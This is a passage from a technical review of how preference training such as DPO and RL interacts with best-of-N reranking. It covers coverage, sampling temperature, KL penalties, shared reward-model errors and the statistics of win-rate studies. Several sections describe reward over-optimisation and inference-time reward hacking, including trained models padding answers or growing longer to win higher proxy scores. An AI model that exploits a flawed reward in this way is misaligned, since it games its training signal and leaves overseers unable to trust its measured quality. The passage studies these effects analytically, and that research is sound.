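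A comparison at equal accuracy gives better evidence that variety itself matters. On algebra problems, a model trained with RL alone and the Think model with its written reasoning suppressed both scored about 49%. The RL model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score but only 7 to the Think model's. However, the Think model was not trained to answer without written reasoning. Voting also differs from best-of-N because it succeeds only when the correct answer is the most common one, whereas a perfect selector can pick a correct answer that appears only once.

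On HumanEval, the finished Think model solved more problems than the finished Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% to 98.2%). The calculation above describes this kind of crossing. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at 16 attempts is four problems.

### The dispute over coverage

Researchers have had a larger dispute over the same question in models trained to reason. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. RLVR does not use preferences, so findings about it apply only indirectly to DPO, but checkable answers make coverage easy to measure.

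*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the reasoning abilities of RLVR-trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". The trained models often did better than their base models with one attempt, but with many attempts their coverage was no higher, and sometimes lower.

An invented example shows how training can raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises this chance to 60% for four-fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero for the rest. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 30% to 48%, while coverage with 16 attempts falls from 99.7% to 80%. No selector could recover the remaining fifth of the problems, because none of the attempts at them would be correct.

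*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RLVR has trouble extending coverage. The model learns from its own attempts, so it has no successful answer to reinforce on problems where every attempt fails, which are the problems where it needs to learn something new. The paper argues that controlling which problems the model sees during training, through a curriculum, can overcome this limit. It tests this by checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

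*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a middle position. RL enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to solve 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong with greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each of these problems from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly, but the model gained more from learning to format answers properly.

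This experiment shows that RL made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but it covers few problems and only ones that RL had fixed. It doesn't show whether RL made other problems harder to solve. Coverage at very large N can also overstate a varied model's ability, because some of its many attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

Unlike RLVR, DPO can learn from answers that the SFT model would rarely write, because its preference pairs can include answers from other models. This could help coverage. In the *Sequent-Prover* experiments, coverage with four attempts was about the same after DPO as after SFT. Coverage is generally a less suitable measure for the open-ended tasks on which developers use preferences, because answers to those tasks are better or worse rather than right or wrong.

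### Sampling temperature

The easiest way to get more varied samples is to increase the temperature, T. Before choosing each token, the system raises every candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10%, they become 99% and 1% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2.

Preference training can sharpen a model's probabilities much as lowering the temperature does, so two models sampled at the same temperature may differ greatly in variety. Keeping the temperature fixed in all four cells shows the effect of training at that temperature. A developer who tuned the temperature separately for each system might find a smaller interaction.

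By the calculation at the start of this section, a change that lowers the mean by a and raises the spread by b improves the expected best-of-N score when m(N) is greater than a/b. Suppose a higher temperature raises the trained model's spread from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers its mean from 0.40 to 0.35. This helps with two or more samples. With 16 samples, training adds 0.17 instead of 0.05. If the developer kept the lower temperature for single answers, the interaction would be −0.23 instead of −0.35, so about a third of the original interaction came from reranking at the wrong temperature.

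The best temperature depends on the selector. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, used Gemma, a family of small open models from Google, to sample answers to competition mathematics problems. With a perfect selector, the best temperature rose with N, and harder problems needed more samples and a higher temperature. With a learned selector, lower temperatures generally worked better. High temperatures produced more bad answers, and the selector sometimes chose them, so accuracy fell faster as N increased. Kirk and colleagues also got better summaries from the best of 16 at temperature 0.7 than at 1.0.

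Raising the temperature enough to restore an answer that training has made extremely unlikely also makes many bad answers more likely. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work which found that changing the temperature does not recover the variety lost in training. They suppressed the Think model's written reasoning at test time and found that this reduced accuracy without making the final answers more varied.

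### Preference training that protects variety

Another approach is to change the training itself. Kirk and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1.0, and found that stronger penalties made the summaries less varied and generally worse. This is unexpected, because a stronger penalty should keep the trained model close to the more varied SFT model.

The direction of the KL penalty may matter more than its strength. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers, so it barely increases when the model stops giving a particular answer. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, so it penalises the loss of any of them.

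Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers half the time each. The trained model comes to prefer one of them:

| Trained model's probabilities | Usual penalty, KL(trained ‖ reference) | Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the usual reverse KL penalty can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for dropping the second answer completely. Forward KL grows without limit as the probability of that answer approaches zero.

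Forward KL is one of a family of measures called f-divergences, and researchers have built versions of DPO and PPO around several of them. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these versions make answers more varied but align them less closely with people's preferences, and the size of the trade-off depends on the divergence. Other methods change the preference pairs, for example by favouring good answers that are also unusual.

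These results show a loss when a system returns one answer, but they do not establish a gain after reranking. That gain depends on whether the extra variety includes better answers, which a variety score does not measure. By the rule above, a developer who reranks 16 answers could lose up to 0.18 from the mean for every 0.1 restored to the spread without a net loss.

### Training that anticipates reranking

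A more direct solution is to train the model for the way developers will use it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, change the reward so that PPO improves the best of N answers instead of a typical one:

1. Sample 100 answers to each training prompt from the SFT model and score them with the reward model.
2. During training, convert the score of each new answer to its percentile u among those 100 answers.
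3. Apply a function that gives extra weight to the highest percentiles, such as exp(10u) for best-of-4.
4. Train the model with PPO and the usual KL penalty, using the result as the reward.

The extra weight follows from what happens when both the trained model and its opponent rerank. An improvement to one answer matters only if that answer is the best of its own N samples and the improvement lifts it above the best of the opponent's N. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the formula in *InfAlign* makes the value of a small improvement at percentile u proportional to

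$$u^{N-1}\cdot u^{N-1} = u^{2N-2}$$

When N = 1, an improvement counts equally at every percentile, but when N = 4, improving a top answer counts 8 times as much as improving a median one. Training for best-of-4 therefore gains little from improving mediocre answers.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation with Google's PaLM 2, using a larger model to judge the results. They reranked answers from both the trained model and the SFT model. At N = 4, the method's win rate against the SFT model was up to 3% higher than that of the best competing training method on helpful dialogue, and up to 8% higher on summarisation. The competing methods included ordinary PPO, IPO and BoNBoN. The gains were larger at N = 32.

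Some of the advantage may come from using percentiles, which make it harder for the model to exploit unusually high scores. Using percentiles alone improved single-answer win rates on helpful dialogue. The choice of function still mattered, since exp(10u) gave the best results for best-of-4. Scoring the extra samples took about 29% of total training time.

Calculations in *InfAlign* show that when the system returns only one answer, the functions suited to best-of-N give a lower win rate than plain percentiles at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The paper's single-answer experiments used plain percentiles, so they do not measure this drop in practice.

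Chow and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks with correct answers. In each training step, the model writes N answers, a selector picks one, and the model learns from whether that answer was correct. In other versions, the correctness check is also the selector, so the training directly improves coverage.

Training for coverage puts more weight on hard problems. Raising the success rate on a problem from 5% to 6% increases the chance of solving it within 32 attempts from 80.6% to 86.2%. Raising it from 50% to 51% makes almost no difference, because the model would already solve the problem within 32 attempts nearly every time. Ordinary RL gives the two improvements equal weight.

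The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the starting point is the model before this training.

| Training method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| For best-of-32 with a learned selector | MATH, one answer | 22% | 26% |
| For best-of-32 with a learned selector | MATH, best of 32 | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| For coverage | MATH, coverage with 32 attempts | 60.0% | 67.0% |
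| For coverage, learning only from correct answers | HumanEval, coverage with 16 attempts | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary RL | HumanEval, coverage with 16 attempts | 61.6% | 59.8% |

Training with the learned selector raised accuracy by about 4 points both with reranking and without it (N = 1), so the gains added up. On HumanEval, training for coverage helped, while ordinary RL reduced coverage by only three problems.

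Balashankar and colleagues object that this training has no KL penalty, so it is unsuitable for preference tasks where the model must also keep its other abilities. The results are therefore better evidence about mathematics and programming than about chat.

They also cast doubt on variety as the main obstacle. The training that improved best-of-32 accuracy did not significantly improve coverage, and Chow and colleagues think it mainly taught the model to cope with the selector's mistakes. Before training, the selector raised accuracy from 22% to only 26.8%, even though the 32 samples included a correct answer for 60% of the problems.

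## Whether the training signal, the selector and the judge are the same

An experiment that combines preference training with reranking uses preferences in three roles. The training signal determines which answers the model learns to write, the selector picks one of the N samples, and the judge determines which system did better. Researchers often use one reward model, or one set of preference data, for two or all three roles. A reward model's scores are only estimates of quality, and the harm from its errors depends on how many of these roles it is used for.

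The overlap can be partial, for example when the DPO model and the selector were trained on the same comparisons, or when the same people labelled the data for both.

| Roles that share a signal | Effect on the measured interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal and selector | More negative, because reranking repeats training's mistakes | WebGPT, GopherCite, SPPO |
| Selector and judge | Exaggerated, because reranking's gain looks too large | The student project by Chen, Luo and Wattal |
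| Training signal and judge | Little change, because training's gain looks too large with and without reranking | A DPO model whose judge also labelled its training pairs |
| All three | Both gains look too large, and the judge misses the shared mistakes | Gui and colleagues, who treated one reward model as the truth |

Using the same signal for training and selection changes the answers that users see. Also using it to judge those answers distorts only their measured quality.

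### When the selector is also the judge

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reranking to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one the selector has overrated. A judge that makes the same mistakes will overrate it too.

The size of the effect depends on how noisy the selector is. If its score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, the share of an increase in score that reflects real quality is

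$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The hypothetical example below assumes that quality and error vary equally, so only half of the increase is real. Training raises average quality by 0.8 standard deviations and reduces the spread of both quality and error by a fifth. The selector picks the best of 16 answers.

| System | Gain according to an independent judge | Gain according to the selector |
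|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 |
| Trained | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SFT with reranking | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Trained with reranking | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The answers are the same in both columns. With an independent judge, reranking the SFT model captures 69% of the combined gain, and training adds 0.55 to a system that already reranks. With the selector as judge, these figures appear to be 89% and 0.30. If training had not reduced the spread, the interaction would be zero in both columns, but reranking's share of the total gain would still look too large with the selector as judge.

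WebGPT's best-of-64 answer beats a single draw 98.5% of the time by the selector's own scores, but only 68% of the time according to Nakano and colleagues' human raters. Using the selector as the judge would have overstated the lead, measured in log-odds, by a factor of more than five.

Some of this difference comes from disagreement between labellers, whose agreement rate is 73%. If every verdict had the same chance of matching the majority view, that chance would be about 84%. An answer that was truly better 98.5% of the time would then win about 83% of human comparisons. Labeller disagreement could therefore explain about half of the gap, and the selector's mistakes would explain the rest. This rough estimate probably overstates the labellers' share, since people tend to agree more when one answer is clearly better.

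### Over-optimisation

Random errors in the selector make reranking less effective, but quality still rises with N. Some other errors do more damage because they lead to over-optimisation, where selecting for higher scores beyond a certain point lowers the quality of the chosen answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without collecting huge numbers of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its scores the gold reward. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or RL, and tracked the gold reward.

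Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the one in DPO. α gives the benefit of early optimisation, and β determines how quickly errors cancel that benefit. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000, so it passed a real test of prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-N, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

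The formula shows what can go wrong when training and selection use the same reward model. Suppose training has worked perfectly by that model's scores, so that one trained answer is equivalent to the best of n SFT answers. Reranking n trained answers is then equivalent, by the composition rule, to taking the best of n² SFT answers. The values below use α = 1 and β = 0.25, for which the formula peaks at about 147 samples.

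| n | True quality of the best of n SFT answers, or of one trained answer | True quality of the best of n trained answers | What training adds to reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.90 | +0.26 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.88 | −0.11 |

With n = 64, each method works well alone, but together they pass the peak and do worse than either. This happens because both methods optimise against the same errors, without any harmful loss of variety in the model's outputs. Shared errors alone could therefore produce a negative interaction like WebGPT's.

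Gao and colleagues did not combine RL with reranking, so this is only an extrapolation. They found that RL moved much further from the SFT model than best-of-N for the same effect, and they argue that KL divergence should not be used to compare the two methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises its KL without making its answers better or worse. The large distance WebGPT's RL model moved is therefore weak evidence that its training went badly. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a slightly higher peak.

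DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold reward. As the trained model moves further from the reference model, its win rate rises and then falls.

Sharing preference data also limits how much the two methods can gain together. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the average gain of any system that learns from M comparisons:

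$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however the system uses the comparisons, so it also covers DPO followed by reranking with a reward model trained on the same pairs. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit is about 3.3 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises it only to about 3.5.

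The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to new answers and make systematic mistakes, such as overrating long answers. The theory therefore leaves out the kind of error that training and selection are most likely to share. Even so, the predicted dependence on M closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

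### Keeping a larger N from doing harm

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* separates the benefit of more samples from the damage. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison model by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where ε is the typical size of the selector's error, and C is larger when the original model rarely writes the comparison model's answers. More samples shrink the first term and increase the second. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the selector's error raises it by about 60%.

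This matters for the four-cell design because the best N may differ between the two models. Preference training should reduce C by making good answers more common, so the trained model should need fewer samples. An experiment that fixes N at the best value for the SFT model may therefore exceed the best N for the trained model, making the interaction look worse than it would if N were chosen separately for each. GopherCite's results on ELI5 fit this pattern, as its RL version did best with 16 samples, but one noisy result is weak evidence.

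The paper also proposes *InferenceTimePessimism*, a method that doesn't always return the highest-scoring answer but accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A few extreme scores therefore have much less influence, and drawing more samples no longer increases the pressure on the selector. The paper compares the method with best-of-N on GSM8K's mathematics problems, using about 8,000 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With a weak selector, OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger selector, ArmoRM, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error, so changing the selector helped much more than changing the method.

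Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of any unusual answer:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the language model.
2. Train a small network to predict how the reward model represents these answers internally.
3. At test time, measure the network's prediction error on each candidate. A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the ordinary answers, so the reward model's score for it is less reliable.
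4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the score, and return the answer with the highest result.

With the OASST reward model as the selector, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. But choosing the most ordinary answer, without using the reward model, gave 80.3% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, that rule reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the reward and penalty combined and 1.7% for the reward model alone. OASST was therefore a very poor selector for these tasks at large N, and the size of the penalty's improvement may not carry over to better selectors.

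Developers can also look for the peak directly with HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues that finds the best N using a set of answers with known true scores. They state that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows, which would make the peak easy to find. This holds if quality rises and then falls as the selector's score increases, but not in general. For example, suppose the only good answers are those in the bottom 30% by score and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The chance of returning a good answer is then 39% with one sample, 26% with two, 70% with 20, and almost zero with 1,000. Testing several values of N is therefore safer than stopping at the first fall in quality.

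### DPO's implicit reward as the selector

A developer who has trained a model with DPO already has something that can score answers. Rearranging the formula for the ideal model gives DPO's implicit reward:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To rerank samples, the system computes each one's probability under the DPO model and under the frozen reference model, then returns the sample whose probability has risen by the largest factor. This avoids training a separate reward model, but the system has to keep both language models in memory.

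*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) says the implicit reward has the advantage of staying matched to the model throughout training. This is also a drawback when the implicit reward is used to rerank the same model's answers, because the training signal and the selector are then identical. Any mistake that made a bad answer more likely also gives it a high score.

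*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports a result that seems to show the implicit reward is not accurate enough. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested well-known models trained with DPO or RL on common preference datasets, and most ranked fewer than 60% of the examples correctly. On one dataset, four such models gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 40% to 42% of the time, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect training would typically have reached more than 90%.

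However, these figures measure how well the model's own probabilities rank answers, not how well the implicit reward does. A model passed the test if it gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, whatever the reference model's probabilities were. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and DPO changes these to −58 and −53. The trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, so it fails the test. But the preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the implicit reward ranks them correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out this difference themselves. Their result is a good reason not to rerank by the model's own probabilities, but it does not show that the implicit reward fails.

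Later tests of the implicit reward itself are also discouraging:

- *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same summarisation comparisons, in the same order. The implicit reward was less accurate on new pairs at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.
- *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reached the same conclusion across a range of datasets, with reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.
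- *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, found that the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model of the same size, ranked 70.0% correctly. When each had to pick the best of several answers, the scores were 31.1% and 49.2%.

The summarisation experiment is the fairest comparison because it held the data fixed. The Tülu and Skywork models were trained on different data, so the type of reward is not the only cause of the gap between them. *The N+ Implementation Details* suggests that an ordinary reward model has an easier task because it learns one score at the end of an answer, while the DPO loss involves the probability of every token. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also found that the two types differ in how well they generalise.

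The implicit reward is therefore a poor selector, because it is less accurate than a reward model trained on the same comparisons and repeats the trained model's mistakes. It may still be useful when a developer lacks the resources to train a separate reward model, but an experiment that used it would provide little evidence about how well DPO combines with reranking in general.

### Choosing a reward model for each role

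A reward model that selects answers well does not necessarily work well as a training signal. *RewardBench 2* tests reward models by asking them to pick the one correct answer from four, mostly on new prompts written by people. It also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from a Tülu 3 SFT model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and general instructions. Benchmark accuracy predicted performance after reranking quite well, with a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to small errors and to style, also found that more accurate reward models gave larger best-of-N gains in programming and mathematics.

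Training results were much harder to predict. RewardBench 2 used 17 reward models to train the same SFT model with PPO. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. PPO roughly matched the DPO model with every reasonably good reward model, although these reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. A more accurate reward model improved reranking but added little to training.

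The match between models mattered more for training. PPO did much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage than the language model or was trained on a different kind of prompt. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark did not improve the language model at all. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found an even weaker link for the first version of RewardBench, where higher scores among the top reward models went with worse results after training.

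These findings give developers a practical reason to train with a reward model closely related to their language model, then rerank with the most accurate one available, whatever its origin. Using separate reward models also makes shared mistakes less likely. However, the reranking tests used only answers from an SFT model. Preference training changes the kinds of answers a model writes, so a selector that works well on SFT answers may be less reliable on answers from a preference-trained model. A four-cell experiment should measure the selector's accuracy on samples from both models, because a drop after training would make the interaction negative even if the answers had lost no variety.

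### Length and style

A preference for longer answers is the best-known error that the training signal, the selector and the judge can share. Chen, Malladi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the preferred answer in a pair is usually the longer one. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to favour length, which works until answers become longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues use length as their example of a feature that stops predicting quality under strong optimisation, and report seeing trained models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Yu and colleagues note that formatting can cause the same problem.

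The invented example below shows why it matters whether the selector shares the training signal's bias. Suppose 10% of the SFT model's answers contain padding, and training on a signal that favours padding raises this to 40%. One selector picks a padded answer whenever there is one among the candidates, and the other does so only when every candidate is padded.

| Model | Padded answers without reranking | Best of 4, selector favours padding | Best of 4, selector avoids padding |
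|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10% | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Trained | 40% | 87.0% | 2.6% |

When the selector shares the bias, almost nine in ten users of the combined system receive a padded answer. Reranking with a selector that has the opposite bias removes nearly all the damage from training, and the interaction could then be positive because reranking has more mistakes to correct in the trained model.

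Training and selecting with the same signal does not always produce the same bias, though. In the AlpacaEval experiment by Wu and colleagues, DPO training on PairRM's preferences made answers much longer, but when PairRM selected from the original Mistral model's answers, it picked slightly shorter ones than average. The extra length may have come from the DPO loss rather than from PairRM. A selector can correct this kind of drift even if it learned from the same preferences.

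Adjusting for length at one stage does not remove the bias from the others. Length-controlled win rates correct the judge's bias but do not change the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length correction in the training loss and found that it did not stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference, relied more on length. To check for length bias, researchers can report average length in all four cells and have the judge compare reranked answers of similar length from the SFT and trained models. If the trained model's advantage disappears in those comparisons, the judge was probably rewarding length.

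## What a win-rate comparison on a few hundred prompts can show

Another Stanford student project, from 2025, combined DPO with reranking and called the two "highly complementary". Its best system won 93.5% of comparisons against the SFT model, while DPO without reranking won 62%. These figures come from a few hundred comparisons at most, and reranking alone could account for most of the 93.5% win rate.

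The students fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 8,000 examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For reranking, they sampled four answers to each prompt and used Nemotron-70B to select one. They also used Nemotron to judge every comparison. The last column below assumes 200 test prompts.

| System | Opponent | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Base model | 94.5% | 90.4% to 96.9% |
| SFT with reranking | Base model | 97.0% | 93.6% to 98.6% |
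| DPO | SFT | 62.0% | 55.1% to 68.4% |
| DPO with reranking, temperature 0.25 | SFT | 93.0% | 88.6% to 95.8% |
| DPO with reranking, temperature 0.6 | SFT | 93.5% | 89.2% to 96.2% |
| DPO with reranking, temperature 1.0 | SFT | 87.5% | 82.2% to 91.4% |

The project's write-up does not state the number of prompts, but 200 is a reasonable guess. A win rate of 94.5% is 189/200 in lowest terms, so the number of prompts must be a multiple of 200 unless ties counted as half a win. All six win rates are multiples of 0.5%, whereas with 400 prompts each would have about an even chance of being one.

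The intervals use Wilson's formula. For an observed rate p̂ on n prompts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a system wins every comparison, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval instead.

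### The missing comparison

The table shows that DPO beat SFT by Nemotron's scores, since 50% is well outside the interval for the 62% win rate. It doesn't show whether DPO helped a system that already used reranking, because the students did not report a comparison between DPO with reranking and SFT with reranking. They also did not compare SFT with reranking to SFT alone.

The paper's appendix argues that SFT with reranking did worse than DPO with reranking, but the two systems were tested against different models. SFT with reranking won 97.0% of comparisons against the base model, and DPO with reranking won 93.5% against the much stronger SFT model.

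The Bradley–Terry model can connect comparisons that share an opponent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the model, A then beats C about 77.8% of the time, because the leads add in log-odds. In the student project, SFT led the base model by 2.84 log-odds and SFT with reranking led it by 3.48. The difference of 0.63 implies that SFT with reranking would beat SFT about 65% of the time.

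The 65% estimate is almost useless in practice because it depends on a difference of five prompts. Out of 200 prompts, SFT lost to the base model on 11 and SFT with reranking lost on 6. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval would run from 41% to 84%. The base model was too weak an opponent to separate the two systems, since both beat it on nearly every prompt.

The direct comparison might have required almost no extra work. The students had already generated reranked answers from both models, using Nemotron's scores to choose them. If the prompts were the same, the students only needed to count how often the DPO system's answer scored higher. The DPO system would have won about 62% of the time, as it did without reranking, if the gains added up in log-odds, and close to 50% if reranking had already supplied everything DPO offered.

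### How much of the 93.5% comes from reranking

Because Nemotron was both selector and judge, the N/(N + 1) formula applies. The best of four SFT answers should beat another SFT answer, sampled the same way, 80% of the time. DPO's 62% win rate makes one DPO answer equivalent to the best of about 1.63 SFT answers, since 1.63/2.63 = 0.62. By the composition rule, the best of four DPO answers is equivalent to the best of 6.5 SFT answers and should beat a single SFT answer 86.7% of the time.

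A different assumption gives a similar figure. Suppose the rewards for each prompt are normally distributed, and DPO raises the mean without changing the spread. A 62% win rate corresponds to a rise of 0.43 standard deviations, and the best of four DPO answers would then win 88.5% of the time.

The reported 93.5% is higher than either prediction, but this is weak evidence that the methods reinforce each other, even before considering how the students generated the SFT answers. Both predictions depend on DPO's 62% win rate, which is uncertain. If the true rate were 68.4%, the top of its interval, the composition rule would predict 89.6%, which is inside the interval for the reported result. Under the normal assumption, the reported rate exceeds the prediction by 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two measurements are independent.

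The write-up says that the candidates for reranking came from top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most likely ones. It gives no settings for the single answers. If the SFT model used greedy decoding, it gave one fixed answer to each prompt, and the 80% prediction no longer holds. The best of four samples beats a fixed answer at percentile v with probability 1 − v⁴:

| Percentile of the fixed SFT answer | Win rate of the best of four SFT samples |
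|---|---|
| 40th | 97.4% |
| 50th | 93.8% |
| 60th | 87.0% |
| 70th | 76.0% |

If the greedy answers were of median quality, the best of four SFT answers would beat them 93.8% of the time, even without DPO. The best of four beats random answers only 80% of the time because, although a random answer's percentile also averages 50, it is sometimes one of the model's best and hard to beat.

Some of the printed outputs make greedy decoding plausible. One of the single DPO answers repeats the same few sentences about nostalgia, and the students report another that repeats "pineapple" dozens of times. Small models often get stuck in loops like these under greedy decoding. For a question about scripting languages, the single DPO answer and the reranked one are identical for about 150 words, which independent sampling would rarely produce. These outputs don't establish how the SFT model's answers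 were decoded, and we can't interpret the 93.5% without knowing that.

The effect of temperature is also uncertain. The students conclude that 0.6 offers a good balance, but it beat 0.25 by one prompt out of 200. The gap between 0.6 and 1.0 is 12 prompts, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 if the results are independent. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two settings were equally good. Comparing all three pairs of temperatures makes a small p-value more likely to appear by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction, which here multiplies the smallest p-value by three, to about 0.12. The data therefore do not clearly show a difference between the temperatures.

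### How many prompts a study needs

A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose two systems meet head to head, there are no ties, and one system's true win rate is p. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference from 50% at the usual 5% level, a study needs about this many prompts:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

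| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 62% | 134 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | 4,903 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. The student project had enough prompts to tell whether DPO's full 62% win rate survived reranking. If reranking had reduced the win rate to 55%, 200 prompts would probably have been too few to detect the remaining lead.

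Detecting an interaction takes more data because it means comparing two win rates, each with its own sampling error. Suppose DPO beats SFT 55% of the time without reranking and 52.5% of the time when both systems rerank. Detecting the 5-point lead takes about 780 prompts. Detecting the 2.5-point interaction takes about 6,300 if the two comparisons are independent, because the variance is twice as large and the effect is half the size.

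The GopherCite results show how little a study of ordinary size can establish about an interaction. On 115 Natural Questions prompts, the interaction was −15.7 percentage points, and on 121 ELI5 prompts it was −0.9. If the four cells are independent, the variance of an interaction is the sum of their variances:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

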